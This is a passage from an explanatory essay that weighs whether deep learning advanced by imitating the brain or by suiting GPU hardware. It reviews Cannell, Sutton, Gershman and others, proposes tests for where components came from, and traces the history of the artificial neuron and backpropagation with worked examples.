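# Did deep learning advance by reverse-engineering the brain or by engineering around hardware limits?

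## Background: neural networks, brains and chips

Deep learning is the technique behind today's image recognition, machine translation and language models such as ChatGPT. One explanation for its progress is that researchers learned how the brain works and copied it in software. Another is that they found designs that made the best use of the chips they had.

The online essay *Brain Efficiency* takes it for granted that deep learning is one of the "approaches based on brain reverse engineering". In *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a history of the field's main designs, Wang and Raj (2017) grant that the ambition to simulate the brain drove early work on neural networks, but they credit the networks' later success more to their depth than to any resemblance to the brain. To judge such claims, a reader needs to know roughly what a neural network computes, a few facts about brain tissue, and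 why chips do some kinds of arithmetic much more efficiently than others.

### Artificial neural networks

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines deep learning as the use of deep neural networks, trained by gradient-based methods, to identify unknown relationships between inputs and outputs. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the output the label "cat". The programmer chooses a function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples, so nobody writes the rule linking pixels to label by hand.

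The building block is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes several numbers as inputs (x), multiplies each by a weight (w), adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias (b), and passes the sum through a fixed function f, the activation function:

y = f(w·x + b)

A common choice for f is the rectifier, or rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the output is 0.7. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the sum is −0.3, so the output is 0.

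A layer is a set of such units that all receive the same inputs but have their own weights. The outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, and the layers between the network's input and its output are called hidden layers. There is no agreed number of hidden layers that makes a network "deep". Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, requires only two but acknowledges that others would require more.

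Without the activation function f, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The standard illustration of why depth matters is "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If f is a simple threshold, with output 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, a single unit divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line. No straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other, but three units in two layers can compute the function. In Hanada's construction, one hidden unit (weights −1 and −1, bias 1.5) gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. The other hidden unit (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5) gives 1 if at least one input is 1. The output unit (weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5) gives 1 only when both hidden units do.

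Here a person picked the weights by hand, but in deep learning they start out random and training adjusts them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this, often many thousands of times. Hanada compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a short way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may stop in a hollow that is not the lowest point.

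The small unit from before can illustrate one such step. Its output for the inputs 2 and 1 was 0.7. If the right answer is 1, the error is −0.3 and the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 0.045. The slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input, which gives −0.6 for the first weight and −0.3 for the second. The slope for the bias is the error itself, −0.3. Subtracting a tenth of each slope gives new weights of 0.56 and −0.37 and a new bias of 0.13. For the same inputs, the output is now 0.88 and the loss has fallen to 0.0072.

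This only works if f has a usable slope. The slope of a threshold is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights. Networks that learn this way therefore use the rectifier or a smooth S-shaped curve (the sigmoid) instead.

In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers that come after it. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the loss, working backwards from the output one layer at a time and reusing the results from the layer it has just processed. Hanada estimates that, for a network with a million weights, changing the weights one by one to measure their effects would take about a million runs of the network, whereas backpropagation needs one pass forwards and one back.

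Even a very small network can learn something this way. Hanada trained one to recognize handwritten digits in small grey-scale images. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, two hidden layers of only four units each, and ten outputs, one per digit. With 3,192 weights and 18 biases, it classifies more than 80% of the digits correctly. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images and apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, classify more than 99% correctly.

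A neural network has no built-in ability to detect particular features. Training produces responses to patterns in the data, and people looking at them afterwards recognise some as features. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) teach beginners by picturing hidden units as detectors for features such as loops or vertical strokes, then warn against this picture. So when someone finds a brain-like response in a trained network, the network's designer may not have planned it.

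### Brains

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A neuron receives chemical signals on its branching dendrites. Some of these signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. When it fires, a sharp electrical pulse, or spike, runs down its long output fibre, the axon. The spike triggers the release of molecules that act on the next cells at junctions called synapses.

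A neuron's spikes are all-or-nothing, but it can convey a quantity by how often it fires. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the animal's body stretches. One can read the output y of an artificial unit as a firing rate, but this leaves out the timing of individual spikes, the great variety of cell types, and the slower chemical signals that change how whole brain regions behave.

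Brains learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, which a survey of neuroscience and AI by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) lists among the principles that early neuroscience established. The strength of a synapse corresponds to the adjustable weight of an artificial unit. An important physical difference is that a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on the incoming signal, so the brain does not have to fetch that strength from elsewhere before using it.

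The word "layer" has two meanings when applied to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It can refer to the layers of cells, stacked on top of one another, that are visible under a microscope; *Recurrent synapses and circuits in the CA3 region of the hippocampus* describes the cortex that first receives sensory signals as six-layered. It can also refer to the stages in which the visual system processes an image, with neurons at later stages responding to more complicated shapes than those at earlier ones. The layers of an artificial network resemble these processing stages and have no particular connection with the six layers of cells.

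Nor does the cortex simply pass signals forward. Much of its wiring is recurrent, meaning that signals loop back to the cells or regions they came from. The anatomical model in *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* gives an idea of the proportions:

| Where a neuron's inputs come from | Share |
|---|---|
| The same square millimetre of cortex | 50.1% |
| Elsewhere in the same area | 28.5% |
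| Other visual areas of the cortex | 18.1% |
| Non-visual cortex and regions outside the cortex | 3.3% |

These are averages from a model whose builders filled gaps in the measurements with rules of thumb, so the decimals are unreliable. Some local connections also carry signals forward from one sheet of cells to the next and may not be part of a loop. Still, other work also suggests that forward connections supply only a minority of a cell's input. *The connections of neocortical pyramidal cells* estimates that a typical cortical cell has on the order of 10,000 recurrent connections, compared with several thousand forward inputs from the previous area and thousands more from higher areas. In the circuit model of *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections*, cells in the upper sheets of visual cortex get only 22% of their excitatory input through the forward connection from the sheet below.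 The digit network described above has no loops, which makes it a feedforward network, but recurrent artificial networks also exist.

### Chips

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann outlined the design that most computers still follow. Brain science played a part in it, and the only citation in his 49-page report was to a founding paper of computational neuroscience, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. But the machine he described is laid out quite differently from a brain. Arithmetic units do the calculations, a separate memory holds the program and the data, and numbers move between the two.

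Separating memory from the arithmetic units makes the machine very flexible, since the same units can run any program that fits in memory. But the chip must bring two numbers to those units before it can multiply them. The wires inside an arithmetic block are tiny compared with those that lead to memory outside the chip, so a trip to that memory takes far more time and energy than the multiplication itself. If the numbers don't arrive fast enough, the arithmetic units sit idle, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck. The relevant measure of a chip is its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second between memory and the arithmetic units.

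A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with many arithmetic units that work at the same time. Chipmakers first built GPUs to draw images, which means doing the same calculation for many points on a screen. GPUs also suit neural networks, because all the units in a layer do the same calculation on the same inputs, each with its own weights. If those weights are written as the rows of a matrix W, the whole layer becomes y = f(Wx + b). Running the network means multiplying by one matrix after another, with the activation function in between.

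Having many arithmetic units does not by itself remove the bottleneck. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. To process a single image, the chip must fetch every weight and use each in only one multiplication. If it processes 500 images together, it can fetch each weight once and use it 500 times. The inputs then form a matrix too, so the chip multiplies one large matrix by another, which is what GPUs do best. The number of operations a program performs per byte it moves is called its arithmetic intensity, and it is high for large matrix products. Training can easily reuse weights this way because it usually processes examples in groups (mini-batches) anyway.

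Other calculations run poorly on a GPU. If each step needs the result of the step before, as in a network with loops, the chip cannot do the steps in parallel. If the connections are sparse and irregular, it may spend more effort finding the right numbers than multiplying them. Cortical wiring is full of loops, and each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a network that followed the anatomy closely would often be slow on a GPU. In such cases, imitating the brain and suiting the chip lead to different designs. The plain feedforward layer is less informative about which consideration shaped the design, since one can describe it equally well as a set of simplified neurons or as a convenient matrix product.

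### What "progress" refers to

The progress in need of explanation is mostly that of the years since 2012, when deep networks began to overtake other methods on one task after another. The main steps were these:

- **2012, image recognition.** A deep convolutional network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, by a wide margin.
- **2016, games.** AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go.
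- **2017, the transformer.** Researchers at Google introduced the network design that underlies today's language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in a text take a weighted average of information from other positions.
- **2020, proteins.** DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement.
- **2022–2023, general-purpose language models.** OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Shankar and colleagues contrast such models with earlier systems built for a single task, since one network now handles writing, coding and data analysis.
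- **2024–2025, reasoning models.** Developers trained language models to work through intermediate steps before answering, and found that more compute spent on an answer could improve it. Hanada takes the story up to the spring of 2025.
- **2026, agents.** Language models now also act as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps. The basic machinery has changed less than the uses: Donner and colleagues, who teach from a 2015 introduction to simple feedforward networks, report that all its core ideas are present in current frontier models.

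## The two accounts and how they can be tested

Hardly anyone holds that deep learning advanced only by reverse-engineering the brain or only by engineering around hardware limits. The programmer who makes the boldest claim for reverse-engineering the brain also gives much of the credit to chips, and the best-known essay on the power of computation does not mention the brain. Some of the apparent disagreement is about words, so it helps to start with what the main authors wrote.

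### The brain account

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes testing the values of future AI systems inside simulated worlds. Jacob Cannell, who also wrote the essay *Brain Efficiency*, includes a short history of deep learning to argue that such systems will think much as people do.

He writes that nearly all important progress came from some combination of reducing the von Neumann bottleneck and using GPUs better, and "directly or accidentally reverse engineering key brain principles and mechanisms". The hardware gains typically came from recasting the work as matrix multiplication. His examples of reverse engineering include the rectifier and attention.

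Cannell's account combines both explanations. On the hardware side, he estimates that a GPU of 2022 could do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory, or roughly a thousand operations for each byte. He considers this gap one of the main reasons why recurrent networks stalled far short of the brain circuits that inspired them. He also thinks that good hardware is harder to come by than good ideas for artificial brains, a view he shares with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the growth of computing power to forecast when human-level AI would arrive.

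Cannell's case for calling this reverse engineering rests on efficiency. He argues that evolution has already pushed brains to physical limits, so that no other design could improve on them in one respect, such as energy use, without doing worse in another. As chips approach the same limits, they speed up an ever narrower class of programs, which he expects to become more like what brains do. Engineers would then arrive at brain-like designs even without studying neuroscience, which is what he means by "accidentally". In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) argues that evolution found the same simple learning algorithm several times, and that researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s but lacked the enormous amount of compute needed for training.

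In a footnote to the 2022 essay, he loosens the term "reverse engineering" further. He means it in the sense that early glider builders reverse-engineered birds, by distinguishing essential features, such as wings that give lift, from incidental ones, such as feathers and flapping. By that standard, a network can count as a reverse-engineered brain even if it has no spikes, no variety of cell types and hardly any of the cortex's wiring.

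Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Cannell on much but not on the efficiency argument. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he asks why a wildly different algorithm could not approach the same physical limits. If one could, better chips would not necessarily lead engineers to the brain's solution.

A more cautious version of the brain account comes from researchers at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and probably contains few that work. The brain is the only proof that such a design exists, so it is a sensible place to look. Studying it can suggest new algorithms and lend support to old ones. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm that engineers already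 have, the engineers have a reason to persist with it even when its results disappoint.

These four authors want to learn the brain's goals and algorithms, not copy its physical details. They accept that for an engineer only what works finally matters, and they distinguish their approach from projects such as Blue Brain, which try to mimic or directly reverse-engineer particular neural circuits.

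They also define neuroscience very widely, as any field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces. This includes psychology, so an experiment on how animals learn to expect food counts even if nobody examined the animals' brains. Such a wide definition makes an influence from "neuroscience" much easier to find. But Hassabis and colleagues mention that the older, symbolic kind of AI, which worked by logical rules, drew partly on a psychological idea, that human intelligence consists in manipulating symbols. By the wide definition, then, neuroscience inspired both neural networks and the symbolic approach they displaced, so inspiration alone cannot explain why neural networks won.

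*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) is the most emphatic statement of the case for neuroscience. It calls neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI and gives as examples convolutional networks, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) and von Neumann's computer design. *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2023. The 27 signatories include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who made deep learning work, so the paper is partly first-hand testimony. It is also an appeal for investment in research that combines the two fields.

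Zador and colleagues concede that the brain's attention mechanisms only "loosely inspired" the attention used in networks, that the guidance AI takes from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings, and that exchange between the fields is far less common than it used to be. They regard this as a missed opportunity. A sceptic could point out that AI made some of its fastest progress in the years when, as Zador and colleagues describe it, AI researchers were paying little attention to new brain research.

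### The engineering account

The standard text on this side is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It starts from the falling cost of computation. The drop is easy to ignore over the length of a typical research project, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed. On that assumption, building in what people know about the problem is one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes the specialized one. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep making use of more computation.

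He draws his evidence from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that build in only convolution and a few assumptions about which changes to an image do not matter.

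The losers in these cases had built in facts about the subject, or their own impression of how they think. None of them had copied neurons. Sutton says he wants machines that can discover things as people do, and a learning method taken straight from the brain could satisfy him if it improved with more computation. So he gives a reason not to imitate the contents of human thought, but leaves open whether to imitate the way brains learn. Cannell quotes the essay with approval.

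Sutton's claim also differs from the idea that designers engineered around the limits of their chips. He argues that methods win when they can use more computation, and he does not discuss memory bandwidth or GPUs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker comes closer to the idea of chip limits with her "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it happens to suit the machines of its day. The two claims would lead to opposite forecasts for a method that scaled very well in principle but ran badly on every chip on sale. Both belong to the engineering account, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

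Michael Nielsen, who writes about science and computing, objects that Sutton makes a claim about what works "ultimately" without saying when. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that the self-play method behind DeepMind's later game programs would have lost badly to the chess machine of 1997. He adds that the best image-recognition networks long used ideas about symmetry and pooling (merging neighbouring responses into one), which people often trace to research on the visual cortex. If he is right, built-in ideas can be useful for many years before computation makes them unnecessary, and a history of deep learning has to account for those years too.

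Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, disputes the brain account more directly. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas flowed mostly in the other direction. He argues that scientists cannot identify a computational principle from neural recordings alone. They have to know what kind of structure to look for, and the theories that supply this knowledge mostly came from outside biology. For example, neuroscientists took their models of efficient coding from information theory and their models of memory from statistical mechanics.

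A defender of the brain account might reply that inspiration is always loose, since nobody would want to transfer every detail. Gershman agrees, but thinks this threatens to make the word "inspiration" meaningless. Giving it more content requires saying which details to transfer, which he believes is impossible without already having a computational theory. He applies this argument to convolution and reinforcement learning, two favourite examples among defenders of the brain account, and finds that both were only loosely inspired by the brain.

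His standard may be too strict, because a finding can send researchers in a useful direction without containing an algorithm. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou takes roughly this position in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022), a published conversation between AI and brain researchers. He says that neuroscience can provide "directional inspirations" about what to attempt, but that the method usually has to come from mathematics and engineering. Gershman himself thinks that if engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track. Hassabis and colleagues similarly say that neuroscience can support existing algorithms, so the two sides disagree more about the past than about what to do next. When Gershman and Chris Summerfield, one of Hassabis's co-authors, debated the question on Brain Inspired's *Neuro for AI?*,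 the host described their answers as slightly different but overlapping.

Gershman also reports in a note that when Harvard founded an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, he told its directors that if they really wanted biologically inspired AI, they should limit its computing to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs. They did not take the advice, but it points to a weakness in Cannell's argument. Engineers should converge on the brain's solutions only if they face something like the brain's constraints, and a laboratory that can buy more electricity doesn't face the brain's limit on power.

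### Opinion since 2025

More recent statements are mostly about what researchers should do next. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, wants neuroscientists to investigate whether the principles behind generative AI's success also operate in the brain, which reverses the direction that Zador and colleagues emphasise. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, responds to talks at a 2024 US National Institutes of Health workshop. He warns that success in fitting artificial networks to brain recordings must not distract researchers from finding out how the brain works.

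The brain account still has supporters. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) lists features that AI shares with parts of the brain, such as learning from prediction errors, and recommends making AI more like the brain in these features. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He thinks that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Animals also keep learning, but his remedy for networks that forget old skills is a modified form of backpropagation.

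Views on whether AI now needs neuroscience are weak evidence about how deep learning advanced in the past. Someone can believe that AI needs neuroscience now but got this far without much of it, or that it relied on neuroscience earlier and no longer needs it.

### What counts as reverse engineering

Both sides like to compare AI with flight. *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, a lecture from CBMM, an MIT research centre, cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's account in their AI textbook that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics. Cannell draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that the glider builders did reverse-engineer birds. They can both be right because a machine can be related to an animal in at least four ways.

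Copying, or reverse engineering in the strict sense, means that a designer builds in a known mechanism, such as flapping wings in a flying machine. In this sense, the aeroplane supports Russell and Norvig.

With inspiration, a fact about an animal suggests an idea, but the designer works out the design by other means. For example, someone sees a bird glide without flapping, decides to try a fixed wing, and gets the shape right by testing models in a wind tunnel. The bird deserves some credit, though it did not provide the design. Zhou's remark about direction describes the same relation between brains and AI.

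Convergence means that engineers and evolution reach similar solutions independently. Suppose a designer who has never studied birds finds that a smooth, tapering body reduces air resistance. The design then resembles a bird because both are subject to the same physics.

A comparison made after the machine already flies is weaker still. The observation that its tail works rather like a bird's may be true and interesting, but it does not explain how anyone came to build the tail.

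Cannell's thesis is difficult to test as it stands because "directly or accidentally reverse engineering" covers copying, inspiration and convergence, and in practice it is hard to exclude comparisons made after the fact. Documented influence from neuroscience would count as direct reverse engineering, and any resemblance without it would count as accidental. Neuroscientists have also described so many mechanisms that a determined reader could find a match for almost any component. A fair count would have to include the features of brains that successful networks lack.

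Byrnes contrasts a "Giant Universe" view, on which a vast range of algorithms could produce general intelligence, with a "Unique Solution" view, on which there is one natural, practical way to do it. He leans towards the second view for learning algorithms, and sees the success of deep learning over less brain-like methods as some evidence for it. He says the best evidence would be cases in which AI researchers invented something and only later discovered that evolution had produced it first. Adjustable weights are not such a case, because AI took them from neuroscience. More generally, a component that engineers borrowed from the brain cannot also be evidence that they reached the brain's solution independently.

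### Three things to explain

The two accounts also get mixed up because "deep learning's progress" covers different things: the choice of neural networks over other methods, the timing of their success, and the adoption of particular components over alternatives.

There is a strong case that the brain inspired the original idea of neural networks. Shimon Ullman, writing in *Science* in 2019, recalls that when Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, nervous systems were the only known systems that carried out complex computations. Early AI researchers therefore turned to them for guidance, and Ullman describes today's deep networks as a highly reductionist model of the circuits in the cortex. But this origin doesn't explain why networks beat the alternatives. They might have won because intelligence needs something like a brain, or because they keep improving with more data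 and compute. Both could be true if brains also owe their abilities to a method that improves with scale.

The accounts differ more sharply about timing. Decades passed between David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex and the widespread use of convolutional networks, and Zador and colleagues suggest that poor contact between the fields may explain the delay. Sutton's argument implies that limited computing power was the cause, and Cannell is firmly on the engineering side on this question. If poor contact caused the delay, convolutional networks should have done well soon after someone made the connection. If hardware caused it, there should be early networks with roughly the right design that did poorly, or stayed small, until faster chips arrived.

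A third possibility is that good ideas are slow to appear. Byrnes gives the example of belief propagation, a method of reasoning with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes knows of no obvious reason why someone could not have published it in 1962. He quotes Cannell as saying that ideas are easy to come up with, but also that a lack of "algorithmic knowledge" now holds AI back. These two claims are consistent only if people find the right ideas soon after many groups have enough hardware. Byrnes would not be surprised by a lag of ten or twenty years.

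No general argument can settle why the rectifier replaced older activation functions or why attention spread so widely. Each component has its own history, and the answers may well differ. It is consistent to hold that the idea of a neural network came from the brain, that hardware determined when it succeeded, and that a mixture of influences shaped its components. Cannell's position is close to this.

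### The tests

One can put the same five questions to each component. All of them can mislead, so it matters how the answers fit together.

One test is what the designers cited at the time. A paper's references and stated reasons are the best evidence of direct influence, because the designers wrote them before they knew how the field would develop. This evidence can miss some influence, since Hassabis and colleagues believe that AI researchers often borrow ideas from neuroscience without saying so. Designers may also mention the brain in an introduction only to promote a method they found in another way. An explanation of a specific design choice is stronger evidence than such a mention, and usually stronger than a recollection from thirty years later.

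One test is whether the brain finding came first. If neuroscientists reported a mechanism only after engineers were using it, its discovery cannot have inspired the engineers. If they reported it earlier, that order alone does not prove that it did. Gershman suggests a stricter test in his discussion of reinforcement learning. If researchers had the biological evidence for years, and the algorithm appeared only once they had clarified the engineering problem, then the evidence was not what they had been missing.

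*Did anyone reach the same component without neuroscience?* People with no interest in brains may have found it through mathematics, statistics or trial and error. If so, AI could have had the component without neuroscience, even if the people who popularized it took it from neuroscience. If the brain also has the component, its independent discovery weakens the case that AI needed neuroscience but strengthens the case for convergence.

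Removing a component and measuring the loss of performance (ablation) shows how much the component matters, but not whether its likeness to the brain matters. To test that, an experimenter has to replace the component with a version that fits the biology less well. If the new version does as well or better, the likeness does not explain why the component helped.

One test is whether the component is still in use. Some methods helped for a few years and then disappeared. A brain-derived component that became unnecessary as compute grew would fit Sutton's pattern. But designers may also drop a good idea because current chips run it badly, so its disappearance does not prove that the idea was wrong.

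The table sets out what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main one for a given component.

| Test | Copying or inspiration | Convergence | Engineering around hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' citations | Brain findings, as reasons for specific choices | Mathematics or experiments, not neuroscience | Speed, memory use or ease of training |
| Order of events | Brain finding first | Either order | Suitable hardware first |
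| Other routes | Few, or much later | Several, leading to the same form | Several, with forms that vary with the hardware |
| Ablation | If copied, less brain-like versions do worse; if only inspired, no firm expectation | Less brain-like versions do worse | Versions that suit the chip do as well or better |
| Survival | Lasts as long as the brain's method is the best one known | Lasts, and later designs become more brain-like | Lasts as long as it suits the chips |

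Cannell himself describes a case in which the design that suits a GPU differs from the brain's. The transformer omits recurrence so that a GPU can process about a thousand positions in a text at once. In 2022 he predicted that human-level AI would almost certainly need a good deal of recurrence, and that feeding a transformer's output back to it as a kind of inner monologue would probably help, though only within tight limits. Reasoning models since 2024 work through intermediate text in this way. Cannell can count that as a step back towards the brain, but the loop runs through written text, and the underlying network still suits a GPU.

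## Where artificial neurons, backpropagation and convolution came from

The artificial neuron, backpropagation and convolution are among the oldest components still used in deep learning, and their origins differ considerably. The original papers are a good guide to what influenced their inventors, but they don't show whether someone else would have had the same ideas a few years later.

### The artificial neuron

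The artificial neuron began with Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, whose collaboration is the subject of Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits*. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they set out to describe the nervous system in the notation of formal logic. A neuron either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false. Their model neuron fires when the number of simultaneously active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "and" if the threshold is two and "or" if the threshold is one. An inhibitory input lets it compute "not".

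McCulloch and Pitts applied their model to an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but feels only cold if it stays there. In their network, the neuron for "warm" fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. The neuron for "cold" fires only if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. They pointed out that quite different networks could produce the same illusion, so they were showing what such wiring could do and did not claim to have found the real circuit.

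They knew far more physiology than they used. Their introduction covers the speed of signals along thin and thick axons, the delay at the synapse and the short period after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. The model rests on five simplifications:

- A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
- A fixed number of active synapses makes it fire, wherever on the cell they are.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
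- A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether.
- The wiring never changes.

Where several assumptions led to equivalent networks, they chose the one that made the logic easiest. For example, they proved that a network in which inhibition merely raises the threshold can do everything that a network in which inhibition prevents firing entirely can, apart from differences in timing. They treated learning similarly, accepting that experience alters real nerve cells but showing that a fixed network with loops could imitate the result. They added that this equivalence did not explain how learning happens. The paper contains a lot of neuroscience, although all three items in its reference list are works of logic.

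The psychologist Donald Hebb brought learning in. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, some growth or chemical change makes it more effective at doing so. Wang and Raj write this in modern form as

Δw = η·x·y

where x is the activity of the sending cell, y that of the receiving cell, and η a small constant that sets the speed of learning. This was a conjecture. Long-lasting strengthening of synapses by activity first turned up in recordings in 1973, when Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported it in the rabbit hippocampus. Wang and Raj trace the idea back to the philosopher Alexander Bain, who suggested in 1873 that experience strengthens or weakens connections between nerve cells. So the notion of learning by changing connections came from theories about the mind and brain, well before anyone had measured the mechanism.

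Hebb's rule also has the practical flaw that connections between active cells grow without limit. In 1982, Erkki Oja added a term that keeps them bounded and showed that a unit using the corrected rule performs principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the direction in which data vary most.

Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) combined threshold units with learning. Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published in a psychology journal and called his design a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". He objected that earlier brain models based on logical networks needed wiring far too exact for a living brain, and that theorists who stayed closer to biology, such as Hebb, described their systems too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they would work. He took from Hebb and others the assumptions that most wiring is random at birth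 and that activity changes it, then analysed the resulting system with probability theory instead of logic.

In the simplest perceptron, light-sensitive points connect at random to a set of threshold units, which feed a few response units. Each response unit competes with the others by suppressing the threshold units that do not feed it. Active threshold units gain "value", which gives their later signals more effect, so the same picture becomes more likely to produce the same response. In one version, they gain value at the expense of inactive units, as if cells were competing for nutrients. At this stage, learning depended on activity and reinforcement, and the rule did not measure how wrong an answer was.

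Widrow and Hoff, two engineers at Stanford, supplied such a measure in 1960. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* described a machine the size of a lunch box with sixteen switches, each set to +1 or −1 to form a crude picture. The output was a weighted sum of the sixteen inputs plus a constant. To train the machine, the operator entered a pattern, read the error off a meter, and turned all seventeen knobs by equal amounts, each in the direction that reduced the error, until the error was gone. A short calculation justified this procedure and leads to the same rule that the single unit in the background section followed.

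They tested it on 100 noisy versions of four letters drawn on a grid of nine squares. With the best setting they found using all 100 patterns, it made 12 mistakes. When it learned from only ten patterns, it made between 19 and 28 mistakes on the full set.

Widrow and Hoff based their method on signal processing, drawing on Widrow's earlier work on devices that predict the next value of a signal and on Norbert Wiener's theory of filters. They called the unit a neuron because it resembled a model of von Neumann's. According to the magazine column *Programming Paradigms*, the name of their machine, Adaline, stood for "adaptive linear neuron" or "adaptive linear element", depending on how comfortable they felt about neural network research at the time. They knew of Rosenblatt's work and cited it, but their derivation of the learning rule does not depend on any fact about brains. Modems later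 used the rule to correct errors.

Statisticians also had a version of the unit. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and Joseph Berkson was using that curve in 1944 to analyse how organisms respond to different doses of a drug. The formula for a single unit was therefore available without neuroscience. McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt took from the brain the idea of building a machine out of many such units. Judging by what they wrote, this was inspiration, or even a very simplified form of copying.

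Later changes to the artificial neuron are harder to explain as copying the brain. Designers dropped the rule that a single inhibitory input could stop a unit from firing, and they gave up all-or-none firing when they needed a usable slope for training. A modern unit can also excite one neighbour and inhibit another, which most real neurons don't do. Designers kept the weighted sum, but it is also the part best suited to chips.

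### Backpropagation

Networks of Adalines proved much harder to train than a single Adaline, contrary to what Widrow and Hoff expected, because their rule needs a target for each unit and a trainer knows the right answer only for the output. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a single-layer perceptron can compute, and many readers thought the proof applied to neural networks in general. The course notes *Historical Context and Timeline* list this misreading among the causes of the decline in research that followed.

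The smallest network with this problem has two weights in a row. The input x passes through weight w₁ to a hidden unit with a rectifier, and that unit's output h passes through weight w₂ to give the network's output y. Suppose x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8, with no biases. Then h = 1 and y = 0.8. If the right answer is 1, the error is −0.2 and the loss, half the squared error, is 0.02. Backpropagation starts at the output:

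- slope for w₂ = error × h = −0.2 × 1 = −0.2
- slope for h = error × w₂ = −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16
- slope for w₁ = slope for h × x = −0.16 × 2 = −0.32

The chain rule justifies the multiplication. Raising w₁ slightly raises h by twice as much, and raising h raises y by 0.8 times as much, so the effect of w₁ on y is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Strictly, the last line also contains the slope of the rectifier, which is 1 for a positive input. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its weight gives w₁ = 0.532 and w₂ = 0.82. The output rises to about 0.87, and the loss falls to about 0.008. A deeper network repeats the middle step for each extra layer.

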